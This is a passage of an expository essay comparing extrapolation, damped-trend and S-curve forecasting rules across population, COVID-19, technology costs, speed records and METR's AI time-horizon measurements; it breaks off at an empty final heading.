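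In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the cohorts of 1900 and 1938, it rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. They forecast gains of two and a half to three and a half months per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, and expect none of these cohorts to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in mortality before the age of five. Child mortality in these countries is now so low that even eliminating it would add little to life expectancy.

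Saving young lives can raise life expectancy only so far, a limit that was predictable because death rates cannot fall below zero. Oeppen and Vaupel knew that most gains before 1950 had come from saving the young, and pointed out that better survival in old age had sustained the trend since then. For a few decades, progress among the old sped up enough to make up for the lost gains among children.

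The 2025 study also depends on forecasts. Most people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so their average age at death is projected from mortality trends, and a medical breakthrough could make that projection too low. The slowdown among children has already happened, so it is the firmest part of the result. The claim that no cohort will average 100 resembles the ceilings that Oeppen and Vaupel collected, and it deserves some of the same suspicion.

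### World population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

A logistic curve assumes that growth slows as a population becomes crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the reverse for humans. People can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population may have better technology and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the population N:

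dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a and k are constants. Fitting 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 gave k = 0.99, so yearly growth was almost proportional to the square of the population. The solution is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Under this formula, each doubling takes about half of the time left until 2026.87, so the doublings come faster and faster and infinitely many fit in before the end. The typical deviation of the historical estimates from the curve was only 7%, and the uncertainty of the final date was five and a half years.

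For a generation, the formula did well. The table compares it with UN estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 500 | 8.3 |

In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the final date. It diverged from the forecast curve around 2000, according to rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?*. When the final date arrived, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to a UN estimate reported in WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

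The forecast's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires the rate to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s and was down to about 1.3% by 2000. The population kept up with the forecast for another two decades after the mid-1970s only because it had grown faster than the formula before then. Anyone who checked only the population's size would have thought the forecast was accurate long after growth had stopped following the formula.

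Von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the acceleration of population growth as well as the growth itself, which goes further than the extrapolation rule, though people often cite their forecast as a warning against extrapolation. World population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 3.0 billion in 1960, a factor of 1.2 per decade. Under the extrapolation rule, repeating that factor until 2026 gives roughly 10 billion, about 20% too high after 66 years. A flat forecast of 3.0 billion would have been 64% too low.

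Von Foerster and colleagues may not have believed in the date. They wrote partly to argue for population control, and said the average family would have to shrink to just above two children. Something like this has happened without any central control. According to WNOZ, women had an average of about four children in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, and the UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

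The UN's fertility projections have erred in the other direction. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, they have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. The decline may have levelled off in South Korea, but births were still falling in Chile and Colombia.

### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many researchers fitted S-curves to case counts and used them to predict when the outbreak would end. Sandberg and colleagues describe a journal paper from July 2020 that forecast a worldwide peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections. Its data ended in mid-June, at about 8 million confirmed cases, so the forecast total was less than twice the count at that point, as is typical of early fits. Confirmed cases worldwide passed 14.12 million in the month the paper was published, and by autumn 2021 they were more than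 ten times the forecast total.

A data scientist fitted an S-curve to US cases in April 2020 and recorded on a blog how an excellent fit stopped matching the data. Even papers that accounted for the known problems of fitting were too optimistic. S-curves fitted the Chinese outbreaks well, but researchers made those fits afterwards, using data from the whole curve.

The most influential S-curve forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its first model assumed that total deaths would follow a symmetric S-curve, so that daily deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. On 8 April 2020, IHME forecast 60,415 American deaths by 4 August, with an upper limit of about 127,000. The actual number was about 156,000. The model dated the peak of the first wave quite well, to mid-April, but predicted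 too fast a decline. A version from late March forecast that daily deaths would drop below ten in the first week of June, when more than 700 people a day were still dying.

Both simple rules would have done much worse than the IHME's S-curve, which was too low by a factor of 2.6. About 15,000 Americans had died by 8 April, roughly three times as many as a week before. A forecast of no further deaths would have been too low by a factor of ten, and a forecast that deaths would keep tripling every week would have exceeded the country's population within ten weeks. On 4 May the institute changed the model to allow for people's movements and contacts, and raised its latest forecast for August from about 72,000 deaths to about 134,000.

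Later in 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a standard format and combined them into an average, or ensemble. Because the teams submitted their forecasts in advance, nobody could drop the failures afterward. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual models. Errors in forecasts of deaths were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead.

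Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases by some weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made by 24 teams up to four weeks ahead. Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the actual number 95% of the time. The ranges contained it less than half the time while the winter wave of 2020 and the Delta and Omicron waves were growing. Forecasts were also poor when cases were falling quickly.

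Overall, most models still beat the hub's baseline, which forecast the same number of cases for each coming week as in the most recent week. This is equivalent to repeating the last absolute increase in total cases. But the models were least reliable when hospitals most needed to know whether the next month would be like the last.

Policy makes all these forecasts harder to judge. In its early model, the IHME assumed that states would keep social distancing in place until the end of May, but several began to reopen in late April. Part of the model's error therefore came from a wrong assumption about governments and would have arisen even with the right curve. A forecast can also change the outcome. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Far fewer died in that first wave, largely because people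 and governments reacted, some of them to that estimate. Since nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened without those reactions, the lower toll does not show whether the estimate was right.

Such reactions also change the shape of the curve. When deaths rise, people stay at home, and growth slows well before the virus runs out of people to infect. Forecasters who fit an S-curve at that point treat the slowdown as the approach to a ceiling. Then people go out again and a new wave begins. Sandberg and colleagues accept that bad government and unforeseen waves deserve some of the blame, but stress that the forecasts were consistently too low. If policy had only added random surprises, some totals would have been far below the fitted curves. One would expect this bias if forecasters mistook a temporary change in behaviour for the end of the epidemic.

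### Why famous failures are a poor sample

These examples don't show how often either rule fails, because people remember forecasts for being spectacularly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's essay has a "hall of fame" of premature S-curves, which ranks UN birth rates third, solar power second and a failed forecast of AI progress first. All three are failures of the break rule because the essay argues against that rule. Someone arguing against extrapolation could cite the forecasts of infinite population in 2026 and a life expectancy of 100.

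A review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand, which are rarely charted, were largely accurate, while its projections for solar power were persistently far too low. The solar projections alone are therefore not a fair measure of the IEA's forecasting record.

Successful forecasts can mislead in the same way. Hubbert is famous for naming 1970 as the peak of American oil production, but geologists had been predicting an end to its growth for decades. In 1919 the chief geologist of the US Geological Survey thought the peak might come within three years. If enough people forecast a peak at different dates, one of them will be right, and others will then trust that person to predict the next peak. Hubbert had a sound method as well as luck, but the same method failed when he used it to forecast world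 production.

Counting failures also favours the extrapolation rule on any trend that lasts a long time. Suppose a trend runs for 20 years and then stops, and two people forecast it one year ahead every year. The one who always predicts the end is wrong 20 times and right once, and the one who always predicts more growth has the opposite record. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 mistakes all come from one trend and have the same cause, so they are not independent. For the same reason, two decades of solar outlooks are closer to one observation than to 20.

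Trends become famous by lasting. A technology that grows quickly for three years and then stalls leaves behind few forecasts and no well-known chart, although predicting an end to its growth would have worked well. Testing the two rules on long, celebrated growth curves therefore favors extrapolation, while testing them on burst bubbles favors predicting an end. To learn how often each rule fails, a researcher has to choose the series without looking at how they ended, and to include the unremarkable ones.

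## Tests across many series and technologies

Forecasting competitions come closer to a fair sample of trends. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has run several since 1982, called the M-competitions. The organisers collect time series, mostly business, economic and population data, hold back the last few values of each, and compare those values with the forecasts of different methods. The first competition had 1,001 series and the fourth, M4, had 100,000.

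Methods that continued a straight-line trend did badly at long lead times in the first competition, usually because they overshot. Gardner and McKenzie responded in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) with a method that gradually flattens the trend.

### The damped trend

The method estimates the current level S of a series and its current growth per period T, giving recent data more weight. Each further step then adds a fraction φ (phi) of the previous step's growth, so the forecast for m periods ahead is

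S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)T

Suppose the level is 100, the series has been growing by 10 per period and φ is 0.8. The next three increases are 8, 6.4 and 5.12, so the forecasts are 108, 114.4 and 119.5. A straight line would give 110, 120 and 130. The damped forecasts never pass 140, because the future increases add up to φ/(1 − φ) times the current growth, or 40.

The method continues the trend in a straight line when φ = 1 and gives a flat line when φ = 0. Software normally chooses the φ that would have best forecast the past data one period ahead.

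A straight line repeats the last absolute increase, whereas the extrapolation rule repeats the last growth factor. A forecaster can make the growth factor fade by applying the same method to the logarithm of the series. Then φ = 1 gives the extrapolation rule and φ = 0 gives the break rule. In the South Carolina measles outbreak, the weekly growth factor on 13 January was 2.06. With φ = 0.5, the forecasts for the next three weeks are 622, 745 and 816 cases, and the actual counts were 646, 789 and 876. But 0.5 is just a convenient round number, and nobody could have estimated φ from case counts that had just sped up.

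A damped trend applied to the logarithms of a series produces a Gompertz curve, because the gap between the logarithm and its limit shrinks by the same proportion in every period. Choosing φ therefore also means choosing a ceiling. In the measles example, the ceiling is 893, while the final total was 997.

Damping can also be interpreted in terms of breaks. If a trend has a probability of 1 − φ, the break hazard, of stopping for good in each period, the chance that it is still running i periods from now is φⁱ. The expected growth in that period is then φⁱT, which is the amount the method adds. A damped trend is therefore a probability-weighted average of forecasts in which growth stops now, after one more period, after two, and so on. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, gives the average run before the trend changes as φ/(1 − φ), which is one period for φ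 = 0.5 and nine for φ = 0.9.

The table shows how this compromise works on a logistic curve for forecasts four periods ahead, where each period is the curve's initial doubling time. Damping and extrapolation both start from growth over the most recent period, and φ is 0.8 per period.

| Share of the ceiling | Extrapolation rule | Damped, φ = 0.8 | Break rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.58 too high | 1.89 too low | 9.14 too low |
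| 25% | 2.78 too high | 1.11 too high | 3.37 too low |
| 50% | 2.69 too high | 1.38 too high | 1.88 too low |
| 75% | 1.87 too high | 1.30 too high | 1.31 too low |
| 95% | 1.16 too high | 1.07 too high | 1.05 too low |

Each number is the factor by which a forecast misses. Damping is the best of the three in the middle of the curve and close to the best near the ceiling. It does worst at the start, when growth has barely begun to slow. With φ = 0.8, the damped forecast can never exceed four more periods of growth at the latest rate, which here is at most a sixteenfold increase, but a series at 1% of its ceiling will still grow a hundredfold.

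### Results from the competitions

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series of the first competition. For each series, they used the earlier data to forecast the last 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months.

| Periods ahead | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, damped | Median error, straight line | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
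| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| All | 18.1% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 8.4% |

Damping made little difference to the typical forecast, especially up to six periods ahead. It mostly helped by making the worst overshoots smaller, which is why the mean error fell more than the median. Choosing better starting values reduced the mean error more than damping did. That change alone let Gardner and McKenzie cut the mean error from 22.9% in the competition's own version of the straight-line method to 18.1%, and damping then cut it to 16.2%.

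The gain also depended on the type of data. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The software damped only about a fifth of these, and the average error barely changed. Monthly and quarterly trends were more erratic, so the software damped over 70% of them, and the forecasts improved. A rival system that damped every trend produced some extremely large errors, and its forecasts were far too low for series that kept growing strongly.

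Gardner and McKenzie later fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the third competition. According to Gardner, the software damped the trend in 84% of them, and in about half of those it left almost no trend. About 12% of the series had an undamped trend.

Gardner calls damping the most accurate extrapolation method on average, though he helped invent it. In the third competition, the Theta method beat it. *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) also found Theta ahead on those series, with damping next. But Theta is a similar compromise, since it amounts to a smoothed current level plus half of the series' long-run straight-line trend. Gardner reports that Theta did much worse than damping on telecommunications data.

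Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put damping trends and growth rates first among five principles drawn from the competitions and their own research. But the gains over a flat line are modest. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) rescored methods on monthly M4 series and found that Theta and a simple average of three smoothing methods (one flat, one straight and one damped) were each 7–9% more accurate than a forecast of no change with a seasonal adjustment. The study also tested TimesFM-3, a Google model that forecasts new series without being fitted to them, and found that it matched good methods from 2018 but not the best.

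A flat forecast does so well here because most of these series grow little over the forecast period. Few double even once, and on a logistic curve the two rules give similar forecasts at such short lead times. The competitions are strong evidence for damping the trend when forecasting sales and economic data a year or so ahead, but much weaker evidence about how to forecast a technology that doubles every year.

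Damping can also have practical benefits. In an inventory system that Gardner studied, it cut the money tied up in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with a flat forecast. A straight-line trend consistently overestimated demand and would have filled the warehouses. But damping is a poor match for growth that is still accelerating because, as *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) puts it, the method imitates the mature stage of a product's life cycle.

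### Fitting an S-curve to every series

A forecaster could instead fit an S-curve to each series and use it to predict when growth will slow. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) tried this on the monthly number of papers in 148 research fields on a large preprint server. They fitted curves to the first third of each series, and again to the first two-thirds, and forecast the next three years. For comparison, they used ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its recent values and forecast errors.

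The median error was 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA. But the mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because a few S-curve forecasts were far too high. Those forecasts were for fields where the number of papers had hardly grown. An S-curve has to contain a growth phase, and the software could fit the flat data best by starting that phase just after the last observation. It therefore predicted rapid growth that did not happen.

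Fitted S-curves usually have the opposite bias and level off too soon. Glavackij and colleagues split their results by stage for a subset of fields, where S-curves fitted to two-thirds of a series had a mean error of 35%, compared with 50% for ARIMA. Their overall advice to prefer ARIMA is therefore sound for young fields but doubtful for older ones.

A neural network trained on other fields did better than both on young fields, with a mean error of 43%, compared with 60% for ARIMA. It sometimes predicted a slowdown where ARIMA predicted continued acceleration. Other series can evidently contain information about a bend that the early part of a single series lacks.

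### Technology costs

Costs are a better test of extrapolation, because many technologies have become steadily cheaper for decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost or price series for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

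y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

where μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and is negative when costs fall. Shocks are permanent, so after an unusually cheap year the forecast starts from the new, lower cost instead of returning to the old line.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. For each past year, they used only the data available by then to forecast costs in every later year, up to 20 years ahead. They estimated μ as the average change over the previous five years, which is the extrapolation rule. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

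If the noise is independent from year to year, with variance K², the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two are equal when the lead time is as long as the look-back, and beyond that the drift error dominates.

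The actual squared errors were about twice as large. Cost changes in neighbouring years tend to be similar, so a five-year average contains less information than it would if the changes were independent. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this and chose its value to match the errors. The match in size was therefore expected, but the same value also reproduced how the errors grew over 20 lead times.

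The next table applies their formula, with that parameter, to a technology whose cost falls by about 7% a year, the median for the 53 technologies. Its yearly noise is also 7%, roughly what Farmer and Lafond found for technologies improving at this rate.

| Years ahead | Cost falls by a factor of | Typical error, extrapolation | Typical error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
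| 5 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Extrapolation is the more accurate rule at every lead time, but its forecasts become very uncertain at long ones. After 20 years, an error by a factor of 2.5 is normal. A longer history reduces the uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of cost changes for solar panels to forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

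The model does not include breaks in trend, although Farmer and Lafond saw several clear ones in the data. These breaks increased the measured errors, but the trends were still useful for forecasting. Errors fell as the look-back period grew from 4 to 16 years, about as much as they should if each technology's drift were constant. If trends changed often, older data would make forecasts worse and a short look-back would work best. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test a look-back of more than 16 years.

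The one sign of slowing was that costs tended to fall a little less than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. This may be chance, because the data at those lead times come from fewer technologies, but it would also be expected if some of the trends were slowing.

The choice of technologies also favoured extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide whether a technology was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. With independent noise, extrapolating beats a flat forecast when the drift is larger than K/√m, whatever the lead time. The significance test also compares drift with noise, so it removed series such as corn, petrol and crude oil, for which a flat forecast would have been better. The result shows that improving technologies tend to keep improving, but a forecaster can't use it to identify those technologies in advance.

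A falling cost also differs from a growing total in that it has no ceiling, though materials and labour may set a floor. A cost that falls 7% a year halves only about twice in 20 years. Farmer and Lafond warn that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. As an illustration, they extended the growth of solar power in 2015 and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar supplied about 8% of electricity in 2025, and a smaller share of all energy, so that figure will prove far too high.

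### How often progress jumps

Trends can also break upward. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology to judge how likely one is in AI. It started with about 90 suggested leaps, many from people who answered questions on social media (AI Impacts, 2019).

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas. AI Impacts measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is over 10 years, large if it is over 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to stand out from it.

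| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (over 10 years) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (over 100 years) | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy explosives release per unit of weight. Chess programs, particle accelerators and telecommunications bandwidth had no substantial discontinuity.

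AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. At that rate, there would be about a 1% chance of one occurring during a ten-year forecast.

The count of discontinuities depends on how the researchers modeled the earlier trend. The size of British warships shows 11 substantial discontinuities by one measure if growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate kept rising. A slow earlier trend also makes a leap look larger. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, counts as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, partly because messages had sped up so little in the centuries before it.

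A discontinuity is a jump in level, not a lasting change in growth rate, though the two can coincide. After a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, for example, the record temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The survey does not look for slowdowns, so its numbers cannot show how often growth ends.

### When one S-curve follows another

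A record can keep rising after the technology behind it has levelled off, if another technology takes over. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling four times as high as the last, and a new one arrives every 16 years. Each technology follows its own S-curve, but the record quadruples every 16 years, so it doubles every eight years on average. On a logarithmic scale, the record looks like a staircase with a constant average slope.

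Airspeed records rose in steps like this for a while. In April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h. Piston-engined aircraft were close to their limit, and the fastest one in level flight in 2017 reached 855 km/h, only 13% more after 78 years. But by November 1945 a jet held the overall record at 976 km/h, and in 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, also a jet, reached 1,822 km/h. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average gain at 16 mph a year before the 1956 flight and 129 mph a year from then until 1965.

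The table tests both rules on the official record at 16-year intervals. The extrapolation rule repeats the growth factor of the previous 16 years.

| End of year | Extrapolation rule (km/h) | Break rule (km/h) | Actual record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1,329 | 755 | 1,323 |
| 1971 | 2,318 | 1,323 | 3,332 |
| 1987 | 8,389 | 3,332 | 3,530 |
| 2003 | 3,740 | 3,530 | 3,530 |

A forecast made in 1939 from the limits of propellers would have been far too low for the overall record. Someone who knew nothing about engines and assumed the same growth again as since 1923 would have been right to within 1%, though partly by luck.

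By 1971 the same habit gave a forecast that was too high by a factor of 2.4. An SR-71 Blackbird set the last record, 3,530 km/h, in July 1976, and nobody has broken it in the 50 years since. No eligible successor to the jet arrived. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15 rocket plane had flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967 and an uncrewed NASA aircraft reached 10,870 km/h in 2004, but the official record is for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. Astral Codex Ten suggests that governments lacked the will to pay for anything faster.

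Cars went through a similar change. AI Impacts reports that cars with driven wheels held the land speed record until 1963, when jet-powered vehicles arrived. The record's annual rate of increase rose from 1.8 to 164 mph. The current record, 1,228 km/h, dates from 1997, while the fastest wheel-driven car has reached 745 km/h. Here too, the first technology levelled off and a second raised the record well beyond it, but no third has followed.

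The forecast therefore depends less on the curve than on whether a successor will come. In 1971 the reasonable forecasts for 1987 were about 3,500 km/h without a new kind of aircraft and perhaps 8,000 with one. Damping the growth factor with φ = 0.5 would have given about 5,300, which fits neither case. An average like this limits the largest possible error, but it doesn't show that the outcome was likely to be near either 3,500 or 8,000. A forecaster could have learned more by asking whether anyone was building a faster aircraft, and who would pay for it, than by studying the record's past growth.

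## AI time horizons: one set of data, opposite forecasts

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and found that growth had already passed its inflection point. The next record-setting model had a time horizon far above both the S-curve and METR's exponential.

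### How METR computes a time horizon

METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. To get each task's length, it pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of successful attempts. If there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

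According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR therefore fits a falling logistic curve to each model's results, with task length instead of the date on the horizontal axis:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's probability of completing a task, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

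The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58. The curve then gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour one, so its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon.

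METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

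METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of h against release date for models that were among the best when they came out, then fitting a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### A new task suite and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. It then remeasured 14 models.

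| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row understates the change because METR kept its old figures for models from before 2023. Among models from 2023 onward, the new tasks lowered the horizons of the older ones and raised those of the newer ones. The original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

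The starting date matters more than the suite. The extrapolation rule needs a look-back period, and on the newer figures, looking back to 2019 gives an annual growth factor of 3.6, while looking back to 2024 gives 17. The data cannot show which period is better. The recent rate is more relevant if something lasting changed in 2024, but it is estimated from fewer models.

One commentator, in *METR Time Horizons*, noticed the faster rate and expected it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent progress had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it was a sizable part. The reason for this forecast comes from outside the time-horizon data, so the forecast does not depend on seeing the trend bend.

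METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

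### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's original horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, with the newest models on its nearly straight middle section. Its typical error was about 5 minutes (a mean squared error of 27), compared with about 18 minutes (a mean squared error of 340) for METR's exponential.

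METR had considered a logistic curve but rejected it, saying that growth showed no sign of slowing and that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues object that METR's original paper placed the inflection far in the future without showing the fit, and that it compared the exponential in detail only with a straight line and a hyperbolic curve. Their objection is reasonable, since readers could not check how firmly the data ruled out a bend in the curve.

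Much of the gap between 27 and 340 comes from how the two sides measure error. Squared error in minutes gives the newest models almost all the weight. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squares, whereas missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 10% adds 0.3. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Because that line was not fitted to minimize squared error in minutes, it was bound to do poorly on that measure.

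Fitting both curves to the horizons in minutes gives a fairer comparison. METR and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, together give horizons for ten of the 15 models. On these ten, the mean squared error is about 40 for an S-curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and about 85 for an exponential fitted the same way. The S-curve still fits better, but by a factor of two instead of twelve, and it has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

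The S-curve fits the early models much worse, although its errors are tiny in minutes. The version fitted to these ten models gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds, a twentieth of its measured horizon, and GPT-3.5 less than one second, compared with a measured 30 seconds.

The choice between minutes and logarithms as the better scale depends on how measurement errors grow. On the original suite, METR's interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both estimates are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction, which favours logarithms. The difference between typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes also looks unimportant, since the newest point alone could be 90 minutes too high or 240 too low.

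Fitting logarithms also has a drawback, because it gives every model equal weight. A slowdown that began with the last three or four models would hardly change a line fitted to seven years of data. Someone worried about a recent slowdown therefore has a reason to give recent models more weight, though not a thousand times more.

Ge and colleagues concede most of these points. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and they call the comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimise different quantities. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that the existing forecasts were fragile, and write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own".

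### Two components and a theorem

Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two components. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI introduced this kind of training with o1-preview in September 2024. In formula form,

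h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the second term counts only for models that use reasoning. The fit put the inflection of the base component at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. On this account, reasoning took over just as the base models were levelling off, and the combined curve still looked exponential.

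A theorem in the paper describes the general case, in which ability is a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Each component adds one unit to the growth rate long before its inflection point and nothing long after it. The growth rate therefore starts at k and falls by about one each time a component levels off, until growth ends. With two components, it goes from two to one to zero.

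The theorem's conclusion depends on holding k fixed. If a third component starts to contribute when the first levels off, the growth rate stays at two. The airspeed record kept rising in this way when jets replaced propellers, and it stopped rising when nothing replaced jets. Ge and colleagues accept this and write that the forecasting question becomes whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which they leave to people who know the field.

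Someone who had applied the paper's method in the summer of 2024, before o1-preview, would have had only the base component to fit and would have forecast a plateau soon after November 2024. But in the paper's own history of AI, reasoning arrived in September 2024. The theorem assumes a fixed set of components, which also implies that the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time shortened after 2023. The fitted model can reproduce this faster growth only by switching on a second component partway through, yet its forecast rules out any further additions.

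### What the next models did

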